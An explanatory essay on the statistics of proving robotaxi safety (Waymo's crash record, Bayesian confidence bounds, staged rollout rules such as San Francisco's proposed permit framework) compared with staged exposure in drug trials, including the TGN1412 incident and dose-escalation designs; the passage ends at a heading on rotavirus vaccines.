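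- In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo. According to the company, the car had slowed to 8 mph to turn right and was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing (2025), relaying local news, reported that a second vehicle struck the rider less than a second later and fled.
- In Dallas on 7 August 2026, an SUV hit a man who was crossing the road and threw him into the opposite lane, where he came into contact with an empty Waymo. This is the preliminary police account, which CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) also carried. Waymo reported that its car had slowed to about 5 mph.

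There may be a fourth. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported in November that a crash involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries.

Other deaths that people associate with self-driving cars should be counted separately. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, but it had a safety driver at the wheel. Gil (2026), in *Tesla Driver Who Plowed Into Texas Home Was Allegedly Using 'Autopilot' Feature*, describes a crash that killed a woman in her mid-70s inside a house in Katy, Texas. The driver told the authorities that a driver-assistance system was on, but these systems leave a person in charge of the car. In the federal file of automated-driving crashes from June 2025 to July 2026, which covers all companies, Reyes found no death except one in Tempe.

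Nobody can compile a complete worldwide list of robotaxi crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* notes that the Chinese government publishes no crash data, though the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go had driven over 118 million driverless miles by February 2026.

Two of Waymo's three fatal crashes fall within its 271.3 million miles. The one in Dallas came after the cut-off, in a city outside the five that the mileage covers. The effect of counting these crashes is large:

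| Fatal crashes counted in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to get the bound down to 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 294 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 465 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 617 million |

With both crashes counted, the record rules out a death rate more than about 2.3 times that of American driving in general, but it does not show that Waymo is safer. Human drivers at the national rate would have averaged 2.8 deaths over the same distance, and a fleet with the same rate would have had two or fewer nearly half the time.

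On present evidence, someone who counts only deaths that Waymo caused would use the first row. The human benchmark should then also exclude deaths that pedestrians or other non-drivers caused, which lowers the benchmark and raises the required mileage above 294 million. For a count of involvement, a fair benchmark is higher than 1.02, because the national rate doesn't count every vehicle in a fatal crash.

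The insurers' institute has a closer comparison. In its study, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles on roads other than motorways, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have had about six in 271.3 million miles, while Waymo had two. If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at the human rate, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, or 9% if the local human rate has fallen since 2024 as fast as the national one. The best available comparison suggests that Waymo's cars are in fatal crashes less often than human drivers, but the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

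Counting every crash that involves a robotaxi can still leave out a death that the robotaxi helped to cause. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers complained only of back pain. Even if they had died, Waymo's comparison would have left out the crash, because it includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Waymo does this to match police records, which leave out untouched vehicles.

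Kalra and Paddock mention a less demanding test, which a new technology passes if it is no more than an agreed amount worse than the old one. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If a regulator tolerated up to twice the national death rate, a fleet with two deaths in 309 million miles would pass, and Waymo would have been close by June 2026. Few regulators would want to defend that margin in public, although a regulator who lets a new fleet onto the road with less evidence tolerates the same risk without saying so.

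### The general limit for software

Computer scientists had reached a more general form of RAND's conclusion in 1993. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini) and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Ricky Butler and George Finelli) argued that some systems must fail so rarely that no feasible amount of testing could show that they meet the requirement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the argument to self-driving cars. Developers might aim for one death in ten billion miles, about a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 billion miles without a death, or 150 years at Waymo's recent pace. Each tenfold reduction in the target rate requires ten times as much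 testing.

Engineers often try to reach very low failure rates by combining parts that are individually less reliable. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 miles, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same mile once in ten billion miles. Butler and Finelli objected to the assumption of independence, because two teams of programmers can misjudge the same difficult case. The only direct way to measure how often both programs fail together is to run them until they do, which takes as many miles as testing the combined system.

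The figure of 275 million miles rests on a similar assumption, since the formula treats each mile as a separate trial. But cars that run the same software can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In April 2026, according to Understanding AI, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles without a death and still be vulnerable to a failure like this.

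Pooling all the miles can also hide a lack of evidence about particular conditions. If 1% of Waymo's driving took place at night in heavy rain, that would be 2.7 million miles, and even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate in those conditions would be about a hundred times the national rate. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing a system's operating domain (the conditions in which it may work) into situations such as "rain, low wind, night", and keeping a separate record for each. They tried this on a program that detects people in road images, and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single pooled rate had hidden. Each situation then needs its own exposure, so the total required rises.

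Zhao and colleagues think the RAND study is too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores everything engineers know about a car before it is driven on the road. This prior evidence can reduce the mileage needed, but only up to a point. A researcher who had revisited RAND's problem wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

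### Substitutes for counting deaths

#### Minor crashes

Safety can be compared over fewer miles by counting events more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied to the RAND study within days that crashes might be the important number. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates.

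The argument assumes that the same share of crashes is fatal whether a person or a computer is driving. Bishop's point about seat belts supports this for two otherwise identical crashes, but the mix of crashes may differ. Waymo's figures allow a rough check that counts serious injuries as well as deaths. For human drivers, about 58 of 1,024 expected injury crashes would cause a serious injury or a death. If the same share applied to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, about ten would have been that severe, but only three were. The chance of so few is under 1%. The assumption therefore overstated the share of Waymo's injury crashes that were this severe by a factor of about three.

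The pattern reverses between severe and fatal crashes. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes among those 58 severe ones, or one in ten. If both of Waymo's fatal crashes are among its three severe ones, as the company's definition suggests, its share is two in three. Applying the human share to Waymo's three severe crashes would have predicted 0.3 fatal crashes, and with that average there is only about a 4% chance of two or more. These counts are too small to establish the true share, but they show why an 82% reduction in injury crashes is not an estimate of the reduction in deaths.

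The kind of crash helps explain why the shares differ. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. In two, nothing touched the Waymo, and in the other four the blame was mixed or unclear. The total therefore mostly measures how often people drive into Waymos. That is relevant to some deaths (the motorcyclist in Tempe is one of the 48), but it is a poor guide to how often a Waymo might kill someone through its own mistake. A more useful count for that purpose is about five crashes in at least 100 million miles.

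The share of crashes that are deadly will also change with the operating domain. About half of the Waymo crashes in the insurers' study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less. A ratio of deaths to minor crashes measured on those streets would be far too low for a freeway.

#### Near misses

Near misses are more common still, and they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page lists reports that 13 Waymo robotaxis entered closed or active freeway construction zones in Arizona and California between 11 April and 18 May 2026. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company off the state's freeways in November after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The state did not need a death or an incident rate to conclude that something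 was wrong.

Turning near misses into an expected number of deaths is harder, because it requires knowing how often that type of near miss kills someone. None of the 13 recorded near misses did, but even if each had carried a 20% chance of a death, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance of no deaths. The record is therefore compatible with a danger anywhere from negligible to enormous. Multiplying the number of near misses by a guessed death rate would give an estimate no more reliable than the guess.

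Someone also has to notice the near misses. Test drivers used to record each time they took over from the car, and companies cited the decline in these disengagements as progress. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend useful for planning tests but not for supporting safety claims. Disengagements can become rarer because the software has improved, but also because the roads are easier or the test drivers trust the car more. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone may not signal the driver to take over.

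Even a well-documented event can be hard to score, because it could count as a life saved or as a warning. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, and that a human driver could not have slowed as much. But parents were dropping off their children at the time, and a cautious driver might have been going more slowly to begin with. Understanding AI places the collision 40 feet outside a zone with a 15 mph limit, while NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, places it inside a school zone.

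#### Simulation

Simulated miles cost almost nothing. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion of them, according to Zhao and colleagues, which is close to the 11 billion in the RAND study. But a simulated record applies to real roads only if the simulator includes the situations that kill people, in roughly the right proportions, and its pedestrians and drivers react as real ones would.

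The best-known result comes from 2021, when Waymo recreated dozens of fatal crashes from nearly a decade in Arizona and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. As Hawkins reported for The Verge, the company found that replacing either vehicle in a two-car crash would have prevented nearly all the deaths. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal mistakes that people make. But every crash in the sample happened with people driving, so the estimate omits any deaths from crashes that only a robotaxi would cause, such as those that follow when a car stops just past a freeway entrance.

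Developers can test a simulator by comparing its predictions with what happens on the road. This works for minor crashes because a large fleet has plenty of them. Testing predictions about deaths requires enough real deaths to estimate a rate. If the fleet's death rate equals that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% requires 96 deaths under Kalra and Paddock's formula.

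## How can each stage of a rollout be limited by the evidence so far?

Only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about how safe driverless cars are, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy them. Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe this problem and propose a solution in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit is already safe enough for mass production. Koopman and Wagner doubt that anyone can establish this in advance for software that learns from data.

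Under an approach called positive trust balance, a company may deploy self-driving cars that it reasonably expects to be safe, even without high confidence, if it meets four conditions. It must test the cars as far as practical through analysis, simulation and road driving. It must follow established engineering standards, although those for machine learning are still developing. It must monitor the cars in use and fix the causes of near misses without waiting for crashes. And it must maintain a safety culture strong enough to resist shortcuts, such as releasing a weak product because a later update can fix it.

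The monitoring is needed because even very thorough testing misses dangerous situations. Koopman and Wagner imagine a company that simulates 10 billion miles of driving using 100 million miles of recorded road data. Suppose there are ten kinds of situation that each arise once in 100 million miles, and that the car will kill someone in any kind that engineers haven't seen in the data. Each kind has a 37% chance of never appearing in the recordings. Three or four would probably be missing, and together they would come up about once in 27 million miles, so the car's death rate would be more than three times that of human drivers.

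Koopman and Wagner recommend starting with small pilots but don't say how small a pilot should be or how fast it may grow. A company could do all four things and still expand tenfold in a month.

### What the record alone permits

Suppose a technology has had n units of use without an event. The chance of an event in the next m units depends on its unknown rate λ, so the calculation has to average over the possible rates. A flat prior treats every rate as equally plausible at the start. After n clean units, each rate keeps a weight proportional to e^(−λn), which is the chance that it would have produced a clean record. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives n × e^(−λn). Since a technology with rate λ gets through the next m units without an event with probability e^(−λm), the average is

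P(no event in the next m units) = ∫ n e^(−λn) × e^(−λm) dλ = n / (n + m)

P(at least one event in the next m units) = m / (n + m)

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026 and, on present evidence, had caused no deaths. Based on this record alone, the chance that they would cause a death in the next 50 million miles (about three months of driving) was 50/321.3, or 16%.

Setting m equal to n doubles total exposure and carries a 50% chance of an event. If a regulator will accept only a 10% chance at each stage, m can be at most n/9, so total exposure can grow by about 11% per stage. If the limit is 5%, it can grow by about 5%.

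Dividing the growth into stages lets the operator stop after the first event, before exposure has grown further, but it doesn't reduce the overall chance of an event. Seven stages of 11% growth slightly more than double total use. If each stage has a 90% chance of passing without an event, the chance of getting through all seven without one is 0.9^7, or about 48%.

The formula is very pessimistic about a technology that people have good reason to trust. After a million miles without a death, it gives a 50% chance of a death in the next million, compared with about 1% for human drivers at the national rate. The result also depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for expressing little opinion, gives more weight to low rates. With it, doubling exposure carries a 29% chance of an event, and a 10% limit on that chance allows exposure to grow by 23%. Zhao, Banks and colleagues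 (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that either prior can be dangerously optimistic when failures are few or absent, because each adds unjustified assumptions.

### Starting from beliefs one can defend

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a belief that evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this value", rather than a complete prior. Many priors fit such a statement, so the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion and updates it with the record.

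Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND problem of showing that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their assessor is 90% sure that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. The worst prior compatible with this belief puts the whole 90% at exactly a hundred times safer. It puts the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where the cars are too dangerous but as hard as possible to tell apart from safe ones. After n miles without a death,

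confidence = θ e^(−εn) / (θ e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) e^(−pn))

Here θ is the prior belief (0.9), ε is the rate the engineers aimed for, and p is the human rate. Confidence starts at 90% and reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND study. An assessor who starts 10% sure needs 476 million miles, and one who starts 50% sure needs roughly RAND's figure. The method therefore reduces the driving needed only for assessors who start with a fairly strong case.

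A death greatly increases the mileage such a case needs. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles. Once someone has died, the worst prior puts the 90% belief in safety at that rate, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against that belief. After one death, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, whereas RAND's calculation requires 435 million.

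The 90% figure therefore needs good support. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking how many similar systems that passed similar checks proved safe over long use. Strigini (2025) uses a made-up airliner example to show how much the remaining doubt matters. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but 10% have one in a hundred. Someone boarding a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. A thousand safe flights would reduce the risk to about 1.5 in ten million, because a model from the bad 10% would almost certainly have crashed by then.

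### Confidence bootstrapping

Less obvious faults are harder to rule out. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further use a record of safe operation can justify when such a fault may exist. They start from a belief that the system has no dangerous fault, in which case its design will never cause an accident.

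Suppose engineers start out 80% sure that a system has no fault that would cause accidents. It has had none so far, and the next stage would involve three times as much use as all the use so far. The risk of that stage is highest if the possible fault would cause about one accident in twice the amount of past use. Such a fault would have had a 61% chance of causing no accident so far, so the clean record lowers its probability only from 20% to 13%. If it exists, it has a 78% chance of causing an accident in the next stage, so the risk of the stage is 13% × 78%, or about 10%. A fault that caused accidents more often would probably have caused one already, and a fault that caused them less often would be less likely to cause one in the next stage.

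The same 10% limit allowed growth of only 11% under the flat prior. Bishop and colleagues give the prior belief needed for various amounts of growth:

| Use in the next stage, compared with all use so far | Belief needed for a 10% stage risk | For 5% | For 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.5 times | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
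| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the record of past use adds almost no assurance. Someone who wants to use a system a hundred times as much as before, while limiting the risk to 5%, must already be 95% sure that it is free of faults.

Confidence bootstrapping means repeating the calculation after each clean stage. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a company's test cars each drive 10,000 km a month. With an 80% prior belief and a 10% limit, each stage may involve three times the use so far.

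| Period | Cars | Vehicle-months so far | Further vehicle-months permitted | Vehicle-months used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 0 | none from the record | 1 |
| Month 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Month 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| From month 4 | 9 | 13 | 39 | up to 39 |

The last allowance would cover another 4.3 months of driving by nine cars, and it would keep growing as they drove. There is no record before the first month, so in the worst case that month's risk is the full 20%. The company would need some other protection during that month, such as a safety driver.

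If a system has an 80% chance of being free of faults, the chance that it ever causes an accident can't exceed 20%, no matter how many stages follow. Under the flat prior, that chance approaches 100% as use grows.

#### From amounts of use to dates

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, so permission for additional use equal to three times the past use lasts only as long as production has already run. If use doubles every month, total use does too, and the same permission lasts just two months, however long the record is. At that rate, the 11% growth permitted under the flat prior would last less than five days.

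Planners can slow production to allow more time before use reaches the permitted amount. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that run for two years in a restricted setting, such as a mine, with enough prior belief to justify future use of up to five times past use. Adding ten vehicles a month after that would leave only 10 months before use reached the permitted amount. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month afterward, would always leave at least 15 months.

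#### Where the belief in fault-free software fails

Bishop and colleagues think a belief in fault-free operation can be reasonable for simple machines in controlled places, especially when a simple, well-tested safety system can stop them. They don't expect it to be reasonable for self-driving cars, which depend on machine learning and meet complicated situations on public roads. In their test-fleet example, the 80% is really a belief that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million km. This makes little difference over the first 100 vehicle-months, when such a rate would add at most a 1% chance of an accident, but matters more as the fleet grows.

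Engineers have also been badly wrong about software. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

If conditions persist from one trip to the next, a long run without failures may only mean that the system has been in easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that further clean tests can never weaken the case for a system if the assessor believes it may be free of faults. Without that belief, the worst-case confidence can eventually fall as clean tests accumulate, because easy conditions become the more plausible explanation.

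The basic form of Bishop and colleagues' method gives no confidence after one accident. They consider this reasonable early on, because a car meant to have less than one serious accident in 100 million km should not have one in its first 100,000 km. But even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have a few accidents, and the method can't yet handle that later stage. A rollout plan therefore needs a separate rule for when to pause.

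### Software updates and new places

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo pools miles across software versions, which gives old evidence full weight, while Koopman's odometer reset discards it. Conservative Bayesian inference can give it partial weight, depending on how sure the assessor is that the change has not made the system worse.

Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has just reached 95% confidence after 69 million miles without a death. The company then updates the software or moves the cars to another city. The assessor's confidence that this is no worse determines how many more miles without a death the fleet needs to get back to 95%:

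| Confidence that the change is no worse | Further miles needed | Time at Waymo's recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | none |
| 99% | 19 million | about 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | about 10 months |

If the assessor has a 1% doubt that the new version is as safe as the old one, the new version needs more than a quarter of the miles the old one needed. With a 20% doubt, it needs more miles than the old one needed from scratch. This is because the assessor was 90% sure from the beginning that the old version was very safe, but has no separate belief about the new version's safety, only a belief about how it compares with the old one. More miles on the old version don't always help, because past a certain point a spotless record makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one isn't.

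High confidence in an update to a machine learning system is hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempted repairs may make the failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement. A company could still limit exposure by releasing an update to a small part of its fleet first while it gathers evidence on the new version.

A change of surroundings can be easier to assess because outside data describe it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 14% of the car's winter driving and 9% of its summer driving. In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones.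 With 200 failure-free summer situations, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little. A company moving from summer to winter would have trouble justifying the same confidence that the new season is no more dangerous. The method doesn't yet cover software updates.

Old evidence is also worth less if the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a program that checks a car's planned manoeuvres and either allows them or intervenes. The program can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. As long as there are no failures, an assessor needs the same number of decisions whether or not the calculation distinguishes between the two types of failure.

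In one case, the program fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that a failure happened needs about 10 billion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. An assessor who also knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more, assuming that even a good program occasionally makes each type of error. Without that assumption, no number of correct decisions is enough, because the worst prior then allows for a safe program that never makes this type of error, and a single instance counts as proof that the program is unsafe.

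An assessor can avoid the extreme result that "no number is enough" by showing from similar programs that every type of error has some minimum rate. But a company should not be able to recover faster by recording less, so a staged rollout should require it to log the type of each failure, the software version and the driving conditions. The version is particularly important because Salako and Muhammad's results apply only between significant updates or changes of environment.

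### Limits in law and policy

American law has limited exposure to unconventional vehicles by capping how many can be sold. Federal safety standards require equipment such as mirrors and pedals, and a manufacturer that wants to leave these out must apply for an exemption. In 2017, according to Fraade-Blanar and Kalra's *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards*, an exemption for testing new safety features let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Congress was then discussing raising the cap, either straight to 100,000 or in steps starting at 25,000.

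This cap was a poor limit on exposure. A private car covers about 12,000 miles a year, so 2,500 of them would drive 30 million miles. A car driving day and night at 25 mph, as in RAND's example, covers about 219,000 miles a year, so 2,500 of them would drive nearly 550 million. The cap also had little to do with the software. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra point out that a self-driving car could meet every federal standard and still be designed to drive straight into the nearest wall. The cap would not apply to such a car, because it would need no exemption.

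They proposed raising the cap only as evidence of safety comes in. The first 5,000 vehicles would drive 60 million miles in a year, enough to detect a 10% improvement on human drivers in crashes and a 15% improvement in injuries. If the results were good, the government could allow 20,000 vehicles, which would drive 240 million miles a year, enough to detect a difference in deaths of more than 55%. Later caps might be 50,000 and 100,000 vehicles, and eventually the cap would be removed. For taxi services they preferred to limit miles, which measure exposure more directly.

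San Francisco's transport authority, the SFCTA, later worked out a similar idea in detail. Robotaxi trips in the city rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, while the state set no minimum standard of safety performance. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes five stages:

| Stage | Cars per 250,000 residents | Where and when | Top speed | Miles needed to enter |
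|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 100 | Almost anywhere, any time | 65 mph | None |
| Driverless pilot | 50 | Mainly quiet residential areas, evenings | 25 mph | 2 million with a safety driver |
| Commercial 1 | 100 | Mainly quiet residential areas, evenings | 25 mph | 1 million driverless |
| Commercial 2 | 500 | Outside the urban core, midday and evenings | 35 mph | 2 million driverless |
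| Commercial 3 | 1,000 | Almost anywhere, any time | 65 mph | 5 million driverless |

To advance, a company must also keep its incident rates below set limits. For every 100 million miles, the proposal allows 132 crashes with only property damage, 75 injuries and 1.33 deaths. These provisional limits are based on national rates for human drivers. The limit on obstructing emergency crews falls from 7,000 incidents per 100 million miles in the pilot to 200 in the last stage.

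The authority tested the scheme on simulated data for an invented company, Omicron. In its first quarter without safety drivers, Omicron had one minor crash in 309,000 miles, or 324 per 100 million. This was well over the limit, so the regulator placed the company on provisional status. Omicron had no further crashes, so its rate fell as it drove more, and it advanced after 1.3 million miles. A fleet whose true rate was exactly at the limit would have a one-in-three chance of at least one such crash in 309,000 miles, so this check would often flag companies that had just been unlucky. Provisional status seems a sensible response, because it lets the company gather more evidence without expanding.

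For deaths, the more serious problem is that dangerous fleets can pass. A fleet ten times as deadly as the limit allows would have an even chance of driving 5 million miles without killing anyone. SFCTA describes its framework as a way to manage risk, which is different from proving safety, and the small fleets and low speeds of the early stages do limit the damage. The last stage is much less restrictive and would allow about 3,400 cars in San Francisco. Even if each car drove no more than a private car does, together they would cover some 41 million miles a year. At that mileage, a fleet ten times as deadly as the limit would cause about five deaths in the first year. An extra gate at 20 million miles would help, because such a fleet would have a 93% chance of having killed someone by then.

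## How do drug trials limit exposure to unknown risks?

Drug developers already expand use in stages, as San Francisco proposed for robotaxis, but they start with a single volunteer. They control how many people take the drug and how much each person takes. For each step from the first dose towards the market, the table shows the highest harm rate that would still be possible, at 95% confidence, if nobody at that step suffered the harm.

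| Step | People given the drug | Harm rate still possible after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer | 1 | 95% |
| One dose level in a cancer trial | 3 | 63% |
| First group of healthy volunteers | 6 | 39% |
| Patients treated for a year before approval | 100 | 3% |
| Patients treated for six months before approval | 300 to 600 | 1% to 0.5% |
| All patients treated before approval | 1,500 | 0.2% |
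| Infants vaccinated in a very large vaccine trial | 34,000 | 0.009% |

The rule of three doesn't work for very small groups, so the first three rows use an exact formula. If a drug harms a share p of the people who take it, the chance that n people all escape is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The early steps are meant to keep the number of people harmed small if a drug turns out to be very dangerous, though they can't show that it is safe.

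### The first volunteers

On 13 March 2006, a private trials unit in London gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, and gave two other men a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that staff infused the men ten minutes apart. Severe headaches began about an hour after infusion, and within 16 hours all six men who had received the drug were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

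The trial had stage gates. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes a plan to treat four groups of eight, raising the dose from 0.1 to 0.5, 2 and finally 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. After each group, the researchers would wait at least 14 days and ask a safety board for permission to continue. These gates protected the 24 volunteers in the later groups, but nothing limited exposure within the first group. The sixth man received the drug at 9 a.m., an hour after the first, about when the first man's symptoms would have been starting.

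Neither the British regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the short intervals, although the application had mentioned a small risk of this kind of immune reaction. The detection lag was also longer than necessary. In monkeys, some of the relevant immune signals had peaked two hours after the dose, but the trial team sent the men's blood samples to an outside laboratory, so the results were not available while the men were deteriorating.

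The Royal Statistical Society proposed a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to emerge before the next person is treated. Treating six pairs, with one person in each pair on the drug and the other on placebo, would require five intervals. Treating twelve people one at a time in random order would require eleven, but would make it harder to guess who had received the drug. The society saw no compelling reason to treat everyone at once apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable data.

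The British government's expert group also recommended giving the first dose to one person and waiting, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported. This practice, called sentinel dosing, is now the default in Europe. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), researchers should start each new group with one person on the drug, and usually one on placebo, and review the results before treating the rest. They can depart from this only with a clear scientific reason.

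Sentinel dosing would very probably have spared five of the six men. All six reacted, so the true reaction rate at that dose was at least 61%, with 95% confidence, and the first man's symptoms appeared quickly. Sentinel dosing protects much less against rarer or slower harms. If a drug seriously harms one person in ten, the first volunteer has a 90% chance of avoiding that harm.

All six people given TGN1412 reacted, which was enough to show that the drug was dangerous. If none of them had reacted, the true reaction rate could still have been as high as 39%. Neither of the two people given a placebo reacted, and a standard statistical test gives a 3.6% probability that chance alone would produce such a split. The Royal Statistical Society thought this greatly understated the case against the drug. Such reactions almost never happen on placebo, so even a few can be decisive, and all six came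 within hours of the dose.

### Raising the dose

Trials of cancer drugs have traditionally used the "3+3" rule to decide when to raise the dose. Doctors first define which side effects would be too severe to accept, known as dose-limiting toxicities. They then treat three patients at the same dose:

- If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get a higher dose.
- If one has, three more patients get the same dose. The dose goes up only if none of these three has one.
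- If two or more patients at a dose have one, the dose is too high, and doctors go back to a lower one.

If none of three patients has a severe side effect, the true rate could still be 63%. If one of six does, it could still be 58%. Many toxic doses therefore pass the rule's test. If 30% of patients would have a dose-limiting toxicity at the current dose, the trial has a 49% chance of moving to a higher one. If half would, the chance is still 17%.

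Doctors accept such odds because patients with advanced cancer may have few other options, and a very cautious starting dose could be too weak to help them. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for the highest tolerable dose in healthy volunteers. For them, one serious reaction that the drug may have caused should halt dosing. The agency also expects researchers to state the largest permitted dose increase in advance, and to take smaller steps where a small increase could cause much more harm.

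Statisticians have developed better rules than 3+3. The continual reassessment method, introduced in 1990, fits a curve of toxicity against dose to the results from every patient so far. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to a chosen target, such as 30%. The Bayesian optimal interval design is simpler to run. For a 30% target, doctors raise the dose if fewer than about 24% of patients at the current dose have had a dose-limiting toxicity, lower it if more than about 36% have, and otherwise keep it the same. If two of six patients had such a toxicity, 3+3 would rule out the dose, but under this design doctors would treat more patients at that dose before deciding. Many trials continued to use 3+3 long after alternatives existed. The US Food and Drug Administration endorsed the Bayesian optimal interval design in 2021.

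These designs choose doses more accurately, but they can't make up for a lack of patients. They do benefit from toxicity usually rising with dose, which means a clean result at one dose is also evidence about lower doses, though it is much weaker evidence about the next dose up.

### What 1,500 patients can reveal

Once developers have chosen a dose, they test it on larger groups. Regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on the size of these groups in a guideline called ICH E1. The European version, the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that don't threaten life. The agency expects companies to treat about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, the agency considers this reasonable assurance,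 by the rule of three, that the rate of such effects over one year is at most 3%.

The separate requirements are necessary because a total in patient-years doesn't show how long each person took the drug. Treating 1,200 people for one month gives as much total exposure as treating 100 for a year, but it can't reveal a harm that takes six months to develop. According to the guideline, most side effects first appear within a few months, so far fewer patients need to stay on the drug for a full year.

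The guideline acknowledges that trials of this size will not characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. With 1,500 patients, there is a 78% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects exactly 1 in 1,000. But a single case of a harm such as liver failure doesn't show that the drug caused it. If a million people then take the drug, a harm this rare would affect 1,000 of them.

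The requirement also depends on who will take the drug and what can be learned later. Regulators may want more patients if animal tests suggest delayed harm, if the benefit is small, or if healthy people will take the drug to prevent a disease. They may accept fewer if the disease is rare. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required companies to monitor drugs after approval. This replaces some early evidence with later evidence, which works only if the monitoring finds problems quickly.

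### Two rotavirus vaccines

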